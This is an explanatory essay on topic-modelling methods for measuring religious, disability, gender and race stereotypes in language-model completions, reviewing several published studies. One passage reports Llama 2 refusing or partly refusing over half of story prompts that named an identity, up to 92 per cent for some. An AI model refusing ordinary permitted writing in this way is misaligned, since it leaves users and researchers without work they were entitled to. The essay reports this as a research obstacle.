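Magee and colleagues also removed every word of four letters or fewer. This is a crude way to remove uninformative words, and it discards many relevant ones, including "bomb", "jail", "sick", "poor", "hero" and "job". The GPT-2 completion about the Christian wheelchair user, "is one more person who can not work and suffer", is reduced to "person" and "suffer", which loses the claim that the person can't work.

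The published lists do include "walk" and "year", which have four letters. The researchers probably removed short words before lemmatising, which reduces longer forms such as "walks" and "years" to their dictionary form. If so, a completion about a woman who "can not walk" would not have added to the count for "walk".

Stemming is a rougher version of lemmatising that cuts off word endings by rule, so "attack", "attacks" and "attacked" become one item. This gives each item a higher count, which should help in a small collection, but it can merge words a researcher wants to keep separate. A common set of rules turns both "disabled" and "disability" into "disabl", which would mix sentences about disabled equipment with sentences about people.

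Magee and colleagues write that they stemmed the words, but the stemming evidently had no effect, because their lists contain both "attack" and "attacked", as well as full forms such as "arrested" and "university". In two of the lists for "A blind Muslim man", "attack" and "attacked" take up two of the ten places. The lack of stemming probably did little harm. In *Comparing Apples to Apple* (2016), Schofield and Mimno tested several stemmers on a variety of collections and found no meaningful improvement in how well the topics fitted the text or held together. Stemming sometimes made the topics less stable.

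### How many topics, and how many models

The researcher chooses the number of topics in LDA, and the software returns that many lists of words whether or not the texts contain that many themes. Steyvers and Griffiths warn that too few topics give very broad lists, while too many give lists that reflect accidental combinations of words.

Researchers can choose the number of topics in several ways. They can fit models with different numbers of topics on part of the collection and keep the one that best predicts the rest, usually measured by perplexity. Griffiths and Steyvers estimate how probable the whole collection is under each number of topics. Other statistical models set the number automatically. Many researchers try several values and pick the one whose word lists make the most sense to them, which is reasonable for exploration but allows them to choose the most striking result.

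Magee and colleagues asked for five topics for each of three prompts. Five was probably too many for "A blind Muslim man". "Police", "arrested", "attack", "mosque" and "accused" each appear in three of the five word lists, which suggests that the software divided one theme into overlapping parts. The five lists therefore probably don't represent five separate findings.

The researchers also fitted a separate model for each prompt. This gives a detailed picture of one set of completions, but makes it hard to compare groups, because topic 1 for one prompt doesn't correspond to topic 1 for another. A list for Muslim men can suggest an association, but can't measure it, because it doesn't show how often the same theme appears for Buddhist men.

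Alternatively, a researcher can fit one model to the completions for all prompts together. The model then describes every completion as a mix of the same topics, and the researcher can average each topic's share by group. If a crime topic made up 55 per cent of the average completion for Muslim men and 10 per cent for Buddhist men, the gap would directly measure the association. The 2021 study had 224,000 completions available for such a model.

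A joint model has drawbacks too. Some of its topics may only separate the religions, with "mosque" and "imam" in one and "temple" and "monk" in another. It may also merge a theme that occurs with only one small group into a broader topic. A joint model is still usually the better choice for measuring stereotypes, perhaps followed by separate models to look for details it missed.

### Random starts

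Both fitting methods begin with random numbers, and the result depends partly on them. Variational inference ends at a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve, although a completely different one might be better. Gibbs sampling can also settle into different arrangements. Gensim lets the user fix the random seed, the number that determines the random start, which makes a result repeatable on another computer but not more reliable.

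Steyvers and Griffiths fitted a 100-topic model twice to 37,651 educational texts, which contained 5.6 million words, and paired the topics from the two runs by how similar their word probabilities were. Most topics had a close match. The least similar pair were both about money, but one featured "gold", "poor" and "rich" and the other "bank", "income" and "tax". Runs are likely to differ more when the model is fitted to only a few hundred sentences.

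Topic numbers are arbitrary, so a researcher can't average topic 3 from one run with topic 3 from another. The researcher can instead match topics by their words, as Steyvers and Griffiths did, and trust mainly those that recur across runs. Averaging over several runs gives more reliable estimates of quantities that don't depend on the numbering, such as how similar two documents' topic mixtures are.

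### Why single sentences are hard for LDA

LDA groups words that occur in the same documents, and a sentence contains few pairs of words. The educational texts averaged about 150 words, and a text of that length has 11,175 pairs of word positions. A 50-token completion may have around 15 words left after filtering, which leaves only 105 pairs. "Arrested" and "custody" might both be common in a set of completions but hardly ever occur in the same one.

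The topic shares of each document are also less reliable. In the four-word example, moving one word from A to B changes A's share by 24 percentage points. Steyvers and Griffiths note that a few accidental assignments can distort the mixture of a short document, and recommend averaging over several Gibbs samples.

Repetition in generated text can also distort topics. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) applied topic models to stories by two chatbots, using Meta's Llama 2 for English and AI Sweden's GPT-SW3 for Swedish. The topic models gave poor results for the Swedish stories, which were short, simple and repetitive. Those stories still averaged about 130 words, several times the length of a completion in the 2021 study. When a chatbot repeats a phrase five times, LDA counts each repetition as evidence that the words in the phrase belong together, so one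 repetitive text can have a disproportionate effect on a topic.

One remedy is to combine many completions, such as all those for one prompt, into a longer document. This gives the model more pairs of words, but the topic mixture then describes the whole batch, so a researcher can no longer see which sentences contain which theme. Another is to use a model that assigns each sentence only one topic, so that all of the sentence's words help determine that topic.

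For their study of race in the Swedish stories, Devinney and colleagues abandoned topic models. They combined the stories about Black, white and Arab characters into one document per group and calculated what share of each word's occurrences fell in each document. They kept the roughly 100 words per group that appeared at least five times in the group's document and had at least 80 per cent of their occurrences there. From these they picked words that were clearly racial or negative, concerned living conditions or were especially frequent, and read the stories that contained them. The method finds distinctive words rather than themes, but it is simple and works with repetitive text.

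### Topic coherence

Topic coherence is a score for how strongly the top words of a topic tend to occur together. Researchers use it to compare different numbers of topics or different methods without reading every list. A common version takes each pair of top words, $a$ and $b$, and calculates their normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

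$P(a)$ is the share of documents that contain $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. The fraction inside the upper logarithm is the lift of the pair. The score is 1 if the words only appear together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never appear together. The coherence of a topic is the average score over all pairs of words in its list. A list of ten words has 45 pairs.

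Suppose "police" appears in 30 of 100 completions, "arrested" in 20, and both in 15. The lift is 0.15/(0.3 × 0.2), or 2.5, and the NPMI is 0.48. If most word pairs in a topic score about this high, its words are fairly closely associated.

The score depends on which documents supply the counts, and the difference can be considerable for generated sentences. Some researchers use the texts they are modelling, while others use a large outside collection such as Wikipedia. If 80 of 100 completions for one prompt mention "police", 75 mention "arrested" and 62 mention both, the lift is only 1.03 and the NPMI is about 0.07. Both words are so common in these completions that they can't appear together much more often than chance would predict, so the prompt's dominant theme would get a coherence close to zero. Counts from all the prompts together, or from Wikipedia, would give the pair a much higher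 score.

Researchers should also use the same word filters when comparing scores. Removing more words changes which words can reach a topic's top ten, so a higher score may come from the filter rather than from better topics.

### Making topic shares depend on the group label

In ordinary LDA, every document's topic mixture comes from the same Dirichlet distribution, and the researcher compares groups only after fitting. A structural topic model includes the comparison in the model by letting the expected topic shares depend on attributes recorded for each document, such as the group label in the prompt and the language model that wrote the text.

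To do this, the method replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a logistic-normal one. For document $d$ with attributes $x_d$, it draws a number for each topic and turns these into shares with the softmax function:

$$\eta_d\sim\mathcal{N}(\Gamma^{\top}x_d,\ \Sigma),\qquad \theta_{dk}=\frac{e^{\eta_{dk}}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_{dj}}}$$

The coefficients in $\Gamma$ measure how much each attribute raises or lowers each topic's share of the mixture, and $\Sigma$ allows topics to rise and fall together. As in LDA, the model then draws a topic for each word from the mixture and draws the word from that topic. The software estimates the topics and the coefficients at the same time.

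Suppose there are two topics, crime and everything else, and the number for everything else is fixed at 0. If the average number for crime is −2 for Buddhist men and 0 for Muslim men, crime makes up 12 per cent of a typical completion for Buddhist men and 50 per cent for Muslim men. The researcher can also estimate the uncertainty of that gap and hold other attributes constant, such as which language model produced the text. An optional extension lets the words within a topic vary by group, so a medical topic might favour "surgery" for one label and "therapy" for another.

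The approach suits short texts because the model uses information from other sentences with the same label to assign topics to each sentence. This also makes it less suitable for judging individual sentences. The model is more likely to assign an ambiguous "attack" to the crime topic in a completion about a Muslim man than in one about a Buddhist man, because it gives that topic a higher prior probability under the Muslim label. The topic assignments of single sentences will therefore partly reflect the association that the researcher wants to measure, although this has little effect on a comparison across thousands of sentences with plenty of clear words.

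### Starting from seed words

LDA may not produce a topic about the group that interests a researcher. Semi-supervised topic models address this with seed words, which tie a topic to a subject in advance. One way is to change the $\beta$ prior. If "she" and "her" have a large imaginary count in one topic and almost none in the others, the model will assign real occurrences of those words to that topic, and will tend to assign words that often appear with them to it too. Gensim allows a separate prior for every combination of topic and word, so a researcher can set this up without special software.

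Devinney and colleagues used a method of this kind called EQUITBL, which combines a topic model with close reading. They applied it in these steps:

1. Split the texts into words, reduce the words to dictionary forms and label their parts of speech, then remove stop words and rare words.
2. Choose seed words for each group, such as gendered pronouns, and fit a model with a topic for each.
3. Fit more than one model where a result looks doubtful.
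4. Take the 25 texts that score highest on each group's topic and read them in full.

The researchers repeated the topic modelling for gender because the first set of English topics seemed to follow the situations in the prompts. A prompt about shopping produces words about shopping, and in a small collection those words can end up in one gender's topic by chance. Fitting three models let the researchers check whether the same themes went with the same gender each time.

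For the close reading, the researchers noted the objects, places and activities in each story, how it described people and their bodies, which narratives recurred and which stereotypes it used. They divided the English texts among themselves by gender, reasoning that people are more likely to notice stereotypes about their own group, and then compared notes. Close reading takes account of word order, which the topic model ignores. Because it covers only the most typical texts for each topic, it gives a good idea of what an association looks like but is a poor guide to how common it is.

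Seeded models depend heavily on the seeds. Pronouns work well as seeds for gender because they are frequent and nearly always refer to a person of the relevant gender. Devinney and colleagues had more trouble finding words for race that were as precise and frequent. Disability would probably be similar, since "blind" and "deaf" are often metaphors and a phrase like "uses a wheelchair" may occur only once in a story.

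### Clustering sentences by meaning

BERTopic instead groups whole texts by meaning, then chooses words to describe each group. Wyer and Black (2025) used it in *Algorithmic Bias* on 90,000 texts of up to 100 tokens each. Three versions of GPT-3 generated the texts from openings such as "Women can" and "Men should not". The method has four steps.

1. *Embed.* A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
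2. *Reduce.* An algorithm called UMAP compresses each list to a few numbers while keeping similar texts close together.
3. *Cluster.* An algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense groups of texts and treats each as a topic. Texts outside any dense group get no topic.
4. *Weight words.* A version of TF-IDF that treats each cluster as one long document picks out its characteristic words.

The weight of word $t$ in cluster $c$ is

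$$W_{t,c}=\text{tf}_{t,c}\times\log\left(1+\frac{A}{f_t}\right)$$

where $\text{tf}_{t,c}$ is how often the word appears in the cluster, $f_t$ is how often it appears in all clusters, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose $A$ is 10,000 and two words each appear 300 times in a cluster. If one of them is "police", with 400 appearances overall, its weight is about 977. If the other is "people", with 5,000, its weight is about 330. "Police" therefore ranks higher even though the two are equally frequent in the cluster.

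Text preparation also differs because the embedding model needs complete sentences. Wyer and Black therefore removed stop words only after clustering and did no stemming or lemmatising, so "not" still counts when the software measures how similar texts are.

BERTopic has a clear advantage with short texts because it can place two sentences close together even if they share no words. "He was arrested" and "officers took him into custody" would probably be neighbours, while LDA would need other documents to connect them. But BERTopic assigns each text to at most one topic, which suits a sentence better than a long story. Researchers don't have to choose the number of topics directly, though the clustering settings strongly affect it. Wyer and Black kept all of BERTopic's default settings.

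The main risk is that the embedding model, also a language model trained on large amounts of text, may place sentences about Muslims closer to sentences about terrorism than their content justifies. The resulting cluster would then partly reflect the embedding model's associations, much as a biased sentiment classifier can create a difference between groups. Embeddings also include the group label, so texts may cluster by the group they mention. Cutting the prompt from every text before embedding reduces both problems, but completions that repeat the label will still be affected.

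### Asking a language model for themes

Researchers can now also ask a large language model what the sentences are about. Typically, the model first proposes themes from a sample of the sentences, giving each theme a name and a short description. The researcher or the model then merges duplicates and drops themes that are too vague. Finally, the model assigns every sentence in the collection to one or more of the remaining themes, ideally quoting the words that justify its choice so that a person can check it.

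This avoids several limitations of word lists. The themes come with readable descriptions, short texts aren't a particular problem, and the model can use word order. A researcher could ask for separate themes for "the person commits a crime" and "the person is the victim of a crime", which LDA can't distinguish. The completion about the deaf Muslim person who sued the city of Melbourne after an assault would then go under the right theme.

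This approach is difficult to compare with older ones because its themes have no word probabilities, so a coherence score doesn't apply directly. Researchers can instead take texts that people have already sorted into categories and measure how closely each method's groups match those categories. In its developers' tests, TopicGPT, an early system of this kind, matched human categories for Wikipedia articles better than LDA did. Encyclopaedia articles are long and have clear subjects, though, so the result doesn't establish how large the advantage would be for muddled one-sentence completions.

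A language model's own associations can also affect how it sorts sentences, as Sachdeva and Boudol found with ratings of hateful comments. It might label an ambiguous story about a mosque "extremism" or, after safety training, describe openly hostile text in milder terms. One useful check is to replace the group label in a sample of sentences with a neutral word such as "person" and repeat the sorting. If many sentences change theme, the model is responding to the label as well as to the rest of the text.

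## What topic models have found in generated text

Magee and colleagues fitted LDA topic models to the completions for three of their prompts, one each with a low, middling and high sentiment score. They removed all words of four letters or fewer, then fitted each model with five topics in 15 passes.

The low-scoring prompt was "A blind Muslim man", which averaged 0.12. Magee and colleagues call it the lowest of the three-label prompts, although their appendix lists slightly lower averages for three others, including 0.10 for "A disabled Muslim man". The middle prompt was "A Jewish woman with quadriplegia". Adding up the separate effects of its labels predicts a score of 0.28, which equals the study's overall average. The high-scoring prompt was "A Buddhist person with Down Syndrome", for which the same method predicts 0.47.

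Each model produced five lists of ten words. The table sorts the words by how many of the five lists contain them.

| Prompt | In three lists | In two lists | In one list (selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blind Muslim man | accused, arrested, attack, mosque, police | allegedly, attacked, islamic, killed, sentenced | beaten, court, london, prison, saudi, stabbed |
| A Jewish woman with quadriplegia | cancer, condition, hospital, husband | doctor, found, israel, israeli, treated | accident, jerusalem, killed, spinal, surgery |
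| A Buddhist person with Down Syndrome | people | buddha, child, disability, experience, problem, unable, world, would | belief, depression, family, meditation, normal |

For the blind Muslim man, about half of the 50 listed words are about violence, police or courts, and every list also contains "mosque", "islam" or "islamic". None of the words is about blindness. The filter would have removed short words such as "eyes" and "cane", but not "sight", "vision" or "blindness", so the models evidently didn't write about the man's disability often enough for any of these longer words to reach a top ten.

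For the Jewish woman, disability dominates instead. Medical terms make up about half of the words in the lists, and her religion is represented mostly by a country. "Cancer" is in three lists and "spinal" in only one, although quadriplegia, paralysis of all four limbs, usually results from a spinal injury. The models seem to have continued the prompt with text about serious illness in general. That fits the medical model of disability, and "wheelchair" is in none of the lists.

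The lists for the Buddhist person are more mixed. Magee and colleagues describe the religious associations as virtuous, pointing to "meditation", "belief" and "teaching". But the lists also contain "child", "mother" and "parent", although the prompt doesn't give the person's age. This may be because a lot of writing about Down's syndrome is by or for parents. The lists also include "normal", "different" and "unable". A sentence that compares someone with "normal" people in a kindly tone could easily get a high sentiment score.

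### What the lists add to a sentiment score

The score of 0.12 for "A blind Muslim man" doesn't show which of the labels the models responded to. The word lists suggest that associations with "Muslim", perhaps together with "man", almost completely displaced those with "blind". A developer who saw only the score might conclude that the models wrote unkindly about blindness and try to fix that, which would probably do little for this prompt.

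Two prompts can also score badly for different reasons. The sentences about the Jewish woman averaged about 0.28, so most were probably negative, like those about the Muslim man, but hers were mainly about illness and his about crime. Reducing the amount of violent text would improve his sentences but change hers little.

The three prompts share no labels, so the lists can't show which label produced which theme. Comparing "A blind Muslim man" with "A blind Buddhist man" and "A blind man" would be a much better test of whether mentioning the man's religion makes the model write less about his disability.

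In the companion article, Robertson and colleagues describe the topics as "common stereotypical associations from media representations". The words "allegedly", "accused" and "sentenced" support a media origin because they are typical of court reporting. "Killed" and "attack" are weaker evidence of a news style, since they could also come from a novel or a history book.

Magee and colleagues see violence, criminality and terrorism in the lists for the blind Muslim man. Robertson and colleagues interpret the lists slightly differently. They put "killed", "attacked" and "beaten" under violence and victimhood, "police", "arrested" and "court" under criminality, and "accused" under both. Their interpretation is more cautious about who did what, since a man who is "beaten" is a victim. Magee and colleagues go a little beyond the evidence, because the filter would have kept "terrorist" and "terrorism",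 but neither word is in any of the lists.

### Stories with the same opening sentence

A stronger design compares groups within one topic model and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) used this design to study gender. The results don't directly cover religion, disability or ethnicity, but they are good evidence that the method works.

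Lucy and Bamman took ten sentences about each of 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary English novels and other works of fiction. None of the sentences contained "he" or "she". GPT-3 continued each sentence five times, which gave about 108,000 stories and 161 million tokens. They compared these stories with the passages that followed the same sentences in the original books.

They fitted one LDA model with 50 topics to the stories and book passages together, leaving out the characters' names. They worked out each main character's gender mostly from the pronouns in the text, and from titles and first names where there were no pronouns. For each topic $t$, they then subtracted its average share in stories about men from its average share in stories about women:

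$$\Delta T(t)=P(t\mid F)-P(t\mid M)$$

GPT-3 sometimes called the same character "she" in one story and "he" in another. Lucy and Bamman used these cases to build a set of 7,334 paired stories. The stories in each pair had the same opening sentence, but the main character's gender differed. The table gives the largest differences in how common a topic was, in percentage points. A positive number means the topic was more common in stories about women.

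| Topic | Typical words | All GPT-3 stories | Matched stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | really, time, want, feel | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Family | baby, sister, child, mom | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Appearance | hair, face, eyes, looked | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Politics | government, president, war | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| War | soldiers, enemy, battle | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Machines | plane, ship, pilot, computer | −0.8 | −0.4 |

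With 50 topics, the average topic has a share of 2 per cent, so the gap for family is more than two-thirds the size of an average topic. This gap halves in the matched stories, so part of it may come from novelists putting women and men in different situations. The matched set also leaves out characters whose gender was identified only from a name, which could also explain some of the change. Across all the topics, the gaps in the two sets were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

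The gender gaps in GPT-3's stories also resembled those in the books, with a correlation of 0.84. This fits the view that models largely reproduce patterns in the text they learn from, at least for gender in fiction.

Lucy and Bamman then looked at stories whose opening sentences were already about family or politics. These stories were more likely to stay on the topic of family if the main character was a woman, and on politics if the character was a man.

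Matching in this way would be hard for religion or disability. Most stories reveal a character's gender through pronouns, but few would mention whether the character is Muslim or blind unless the prompt did.

### Reading the stories behind a topic

Devinney and colleagues fitted topic models to stories by Llama 2 and GPT-SW3, using seed words for gender, religion and race. They found no distinct topics for religion or race in either English or Swedish, so their topic results cover only gender.

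They suggest this is because the seed words for religion and race were rare and Llama 2 often refused to write the story. It fully or partly refused 55.4 per cent of prompts that named an identity, compared with 3.9 per cent of prompts about "someone" or "a person". The rate ranged from 9.8 per cent for "a man" to 92.2 per cent for "a white Christian". Each identity appeared in 153 English prompts, so only about 12 prompts about a white Christian got a full answer, far too few for a topic model to learn anything about the group. The refusals also make comparisons of the remaining stories less reliable, because the stories Llama 2 did write may be unusually harmless.

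Every English model linked women with emotions, but the topic for men varied. Among the models fitted to prompts that named an identity, it concerned travel in two and a party or special feeling in the third. When the researchers read the 25 stories that best matched the men's topic in one of those models, most were about weddings and parties. They suspect that these themes came from the situations in the prompts and became attached to men by accident. If they had fitted only one model and not read the stories, they could have concluded that Llama 2 associates men with weddings.

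The Swedish topics were more consistent. Women were associated with relationships and home life, men with public life, and non-binary people with questions of identity. Of the 25 most typical stories for women, nine described someone who was frightened, often of the dark or of being alone. Of the 25 for men, 11 mentioned a job.

The researchers studied ethnicity in the Swedish stories with keywords and close reading. They generated 900 stories each about Black, white and Arab characters, on mental illness, losing and conflict with somebody. "Terrorist" appears in four stories about Arab characters, and in all four another character uses it to insult the main character. In a word list, the word would look like the familiar stereotype. The stories still associate Arabs with terrorism, but they portray the accusation as abuse.

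A search for words such as "hit" and "knife" showed clearer differences. Devinney and colleagues looked at violent stories in which the main character and the other person were not explicitly of the same race. The main character was the attacker in 78 of 93 such stories about Black characters (84 per cent, although the article gives 86), 60 of 93 about white characters (65 per cent) and 31 of 45 about Arab characters (69 per cent). The gap between Black and white characters is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between Arab and white characters could be.

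In 64 per cent of the violent stories about white characters, the opponent was described as Black. Devinney and colleagues find this remarkable for a Swedish model, GPT-SW3, and think it reflects an American point of view. The model's training corpus does contain a large amount of English text. A topic model could have found a violent theme in these stories, but the researchers had to read them to learn who attacked whom.

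### Nine million tokens about women and men

Wyer and Black, at Durham University, used BERTopic to cluster about nine million tokens of GPT-3's completions of prompts that mentioned only women, men or people. The study was about gender, but two of the themes that emerged were religious.

For women, the largest topic was rape and other sexual violence, followed by abortion. Together these made up 24 per cent of the texts in the 15 largest topics. For men, the two largest topics were God and superheroes, which together made up 56 per cent. Older religious writing often uses "men" to mean people in general, so an opening like "Men cannot" may have prompted GPT-3 to produce that kind of text. For "people", 58 per cent of the texts in the top 15 were about rudeness, presumably because one of the openings was "Why are people so".

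When Wyer and Black clustered all the texts together, one topic was about Muslims, and "hijab" ranked high in it. None of the prompts mentioned religion, so GPT-3 associated Muslims and Muslim women's clothing with general statements about what women and men can or should do. The word list doesn't show whether those texts criticised the hijab, defended it or just described it.

*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026), a follow-up study, covers 450,000 completions from OpenAI models between GPT-2 and GPT-5. It includes a joint topic model for each language model, which shows how much of a topic came from each set of prompts. In the original GPT-3, the topic about sexual violence contained 325 of 30,000 texts, and 59 per cent of these came from prompts about women. That is about 190 of the 10,000 completions about women, or 2 per cent.

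The two studies clustered the texts differently, so the topic may have been larger in the first. But even the largest topic for a group can contain only a small share of its texts. In the joint model, the remaining 41 per cent came from prompts about men or people. Wyer and Black reported no such theme for either, probably because it was too small to stand out in their separate topic models.

The follow-up also found an association between India and sexual violence. A topic in GPT-2 Large combined "india", "delhi" and "bjp", the initials of India's governing party, with "rape" and "women". It contained 265 texts, 70 per cent of them from prompts about women. GPT-2 XL had a similar but smaller topic. Both probably come from news coverage of sexual violence in India. Like the Muslim topic, they are useful evidence because the researchers weren't looking for them and hadn't put religion or nationality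 in the prompts.

### Newer models

In GPT-4 and GPT-5, Wyer and colleagues found no topics with "rape" or "raped" among the top eight words. Eight topics did contain related words such as "harassment" or "abuse", but the texts in those topics said that nobody should suffer such treatment. The word list for one of these topics begins "not, discriminated, against, harassment, subjected". The change is a clear improvement, but readers would miss it if they overlooked the word "not".

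Wyer and colleagues argue that discrimination has changed form rather than disappeared, which they call "harm laundering". Their main example is a topic whose top words include "breast" and "cancer". It contains 1,997 GPT-5 texts, all from prompts about men. Breast cancer appeared in 701 of the 10,000 completions about men and in none of the 10,000 about women. The researchers interpret this as leaving women out of discussion of a disease that mostly affects them.

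A simpler explanation is that the texts may reflect which questions are worth asking. GPT-5 received only the words "Men can", with no instruction, and the published example is a reply that offers possible questions, such as whether men can get breast cancer. People do wonder about this, whereas hardly anyone needs to ask whether women can. In a blind check of 23 texts from the topic, human readers marked none as demeaning or stereotyping. Wyer and colleagues accept that the individual texts are harmless and say that the harm lies in their distribution, but the same explanation may account for most of that distribution.

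Their evidence that text about women became less varied is more convincing. Completions about women had 91 topics for every 100 in completions about men for GPT-2, 106 for GPT-3 and 58 for GPT-4. The five largest topics accounted for 17 per cent of the texts about women for GPT-2 and 44 per cent for GPT-4. One GPT-4 topic includes the words "can", "inspire", "anything", "set" and "minds", and a typical completion says that women can achieve anything they set their minds to. A sentiment classifier would rate such sentences as positive however often the model repeated them.

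The share of completions about women that named at least two kinds of identity, such as gender and religion, or gender and disability, fell from 31 per cent for GPT-2 to 1 per cent for GPT-4. A topic about Muslim women is therefore much less likely to appear unprompted in a newer model's text, so researchers who want to know how the model writes about Muslims or disabled people now have to name them in the prompt.

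Few researchers have done that with newer models and then applied a topic model. In the closest study, *Digital prejudices*, Chua, Chen and colleagues collected 94,821 narratives about gender, race and religion from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Gemini and Bing Chat, and analysed them with topic modelling and sentiment analysis. The narratives came from only 12 pairs of open-ended prompts, or nearly 4,000 per prompt on average. This is plenty of text for a topic model, but with so few prompts, the themes could depend heavily on the situations the researchers chose.

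Chua and colleagues did not test disability, so the lists from 2021 are almost the only topic-model evidence about it. Other studies of newer models use different writing tasks. Bombieri and colleagues had models write social media posts from the perspective of disabled people. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) sorts chatbots' financial advice into themes and counts them. ChatGPT's messages had 120 instances of religious framing and 104 of technical framing.

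## Where topic lists mislead, and how to check them

The word lists for "A blind Muslim man" contain "police", "arrested" and "mosque". The models may well have learned to associate Muslims with crime, but the lists alone don't establish it. That conclusion assumes that the listed words represent the sentences fairly, that the man in those sentences is the criminal, and that the label "Muslim" led to the crime theme, rather than "man" or the combination of labels.

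### What the three topic models leave open

Magee and colleagues fitted topic models to only 3 of their 280 prompts, which they chose by sentiment score. This makes the results partly circular. A classifier scores sentences about killings and arrests as negative, so a prompt with a very low score was likely to have grim words in its lists. The lists help show which grim subject the models wrote about. They add little evidence that the models treat this group worse than others, because the researchers picked the prompt for its low score.

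There are no topic models for "A man", "A blind man" or "A Muslim man", so the effect of combining the labels is unknown, which is a serious gap in a study of intersectional bias. Magee and colleagues conclude from the topic models that intersectional bias differs in form as well as degree, but the lists for "A Muslim man" might look just like those for "A blind Muslim man". The sentiment scores give some reason to expect this, since adding up the separate effects of the three labels gives a predicted score of 0.14 for "A blind Muslim man", close to the actual 0.12.

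The filter for short words also distorts the lists. It discards "help" and "love" as well as "bomb" and "jail", so it doesn't consistently make the sentences look better or worse. But it hides some subjects more than others. For example, it removes "shot" but keeps "stabbed", which makes shootings harder to see than knife attacks.

The filter affects one of the study's comparisons. Magee and colleagues write that family is significant in the lists for the Jewish woman and the Buddhist person but absent from those for the Muslim man. Half of the family words in the Jewish woman's lists are "husband", but the equivalent word for the man, "wife", is too short to pass the filter, as is "son". One of his lists does contain "child".

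A topic model also splits names into separate words and ignores grammar. One list for the Muslim man includes "state", "united", "islamic" and "saudi". "State" could come from "Islamic State" or from "United States", which would suggest different stories. "Attacked" is in two of the lists, but neither shows who attacked whom.

The published lists don't include probabilities either. If each of the 800 completions left about 15 usable words, five equal topics would have about 2,400 words each. A word with a probability of 1 per cent in its topic would then occur only about 24 times. Words near the end of a list may therefore come from a small share of the sentences.

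Magee and colleagues call their topic modelling exploratory. They used it to find out what explained the sentiment scores, and three prompts are a reasonable start for that. It also seems unlikely that a word filter could produce so many words about crime from sentences about ordinary life. The lists are good evidence that the models often wrote about crime after this prompt, but much weaker evidence about who committed it or what the word "blind" contributed.

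### A design that separates the labels

The missing comparisons would need no new text, since the 280 prompts already include "A man", "A blind man" and "A Muslim man". A researcher could fit one topic model to the completions for these three prompts and "A blind Muslim man", 800 for each, and assign every sentence to its main topic. Suppose a topic about violence accounts for the following shares of the sentences, which are invented for illustration.

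| | No religion | Muslim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disability | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Blind | 12% | 45% | 33 points |
| Difference | 2 points | 5 points | 3 points |

The figure in the bottom right corner is the interaction, which measures how much more the word "blind" adds for a Muslim man than for a man of no stated religion:

$$(45-40)-(12-10)=3$$

Its margin of error combines the uncertainty of all four shares:

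$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90+0.12\times0.88+0.40\times0.60+0.45\times0.55}{800}}\approx0.057$$

The interaction is therefore 3 points, give or take 5.7, and could easily be zero. The religion label adds 30 points, give or take 4, when the prompt doesn't mention blindness. In this example, the religion label accounts for nearly all of the violence, and combining it with blindness adds nothing detectable.

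A researcher who compared only the two Muslim prompts might report a special bias against blind Muslim men. The gap between 40 and 45 per cent is 5 points, give or take 4.8, which is just statistically significant. But "blind" also adds 2 points without the religion label, and the data aren't precise enough to distinguish an effect of 2 points from an effect of 5.

The result doesn't rule out a small interaction. A study would need about 6,000 completions per prompt to have a four in five chance of detecting a real interaction of 3 points.

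Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In this example, "blind" multiplies the odds of violence by 1.23 with or without the religion label, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the results, or they may be tempted to report whichever one shows an effect.

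The margins above treat every sentence as independent evidence, although the 800 sentences come from only eight models. Repeating the calculation for each model would show whether the results agree. Prompts about men of other religions would also help, because "A man" is a poor baseline. If "A Buddhist man" and "A Christian man" led to violence in about 10 per cent of sentences, as "A man" did, the case that "Muslim" has a specific effect would be much stronger.

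### Can people make sense of the lists?

Even a well-designed comparison is of little use if the topic has no clear meaning. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) used a task called word intrusion to test whether topics made sense to people. They took the five most probable words in a topic, added one that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and asked people to find the intruder. In a set such as "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people easily choose "apple". If the topic has no clear theme, they have to guess.

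Eight people did each task, using topics from about 8,400 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Many topics made sense to them, and LDA did better than two other methods in most cases. But some topics contained words that seemed out of place. In a topic with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the model's most probable words for that topic.

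The topic-modelling method that best predicted unseen text generally had the topics that people found hardest to interpret. Many researchers choose the number of topics by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, so this choice can make the lists less useful to a reader.

Another topic from the newspaper articles had the top words "americans", "japanese", "jewish", "states" and "terrorist". A reader can't tell from these words alone whether the topic reflects a stereotype associating Jewish people with terrorism, reports of attacks on Jewish people, or a mix of several kinds of foreign news.

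#### Coherence scores and human judgement

Having people evaluate topics is slow, so researchers largely replaced it with automatic coherence scores such as NPMI, which is based on how often words occur together. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined 40 papers on newer topic models that use neural networks. All 40 claimed better coherence, but none had systematically tested that claim with human evaluators.

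Hoyle and colleagues then ran tests with at least 15 people per topic. The correlation between automatic scores and human judgements ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task, the score and the text that supplied the word counts. One of three topic models was clearly the best by NPMI, but none was clearly the best by people's answers. Even for the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the significant differences between sets of topics did not appear in human judgements.

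*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) found an even clearer mismatch between coherence scores and human judgement. It compared six methods on 16,917 articles about the philosophy of science. Ten philosophy students supplied the human judgements, five for each of two tasks. Top2Vec had the highest coherence, but the students found the intruder in its lists only 69 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of the six. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest success rate, at 90 per cent. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a high coherence score is no substitute for showing the lists to people.

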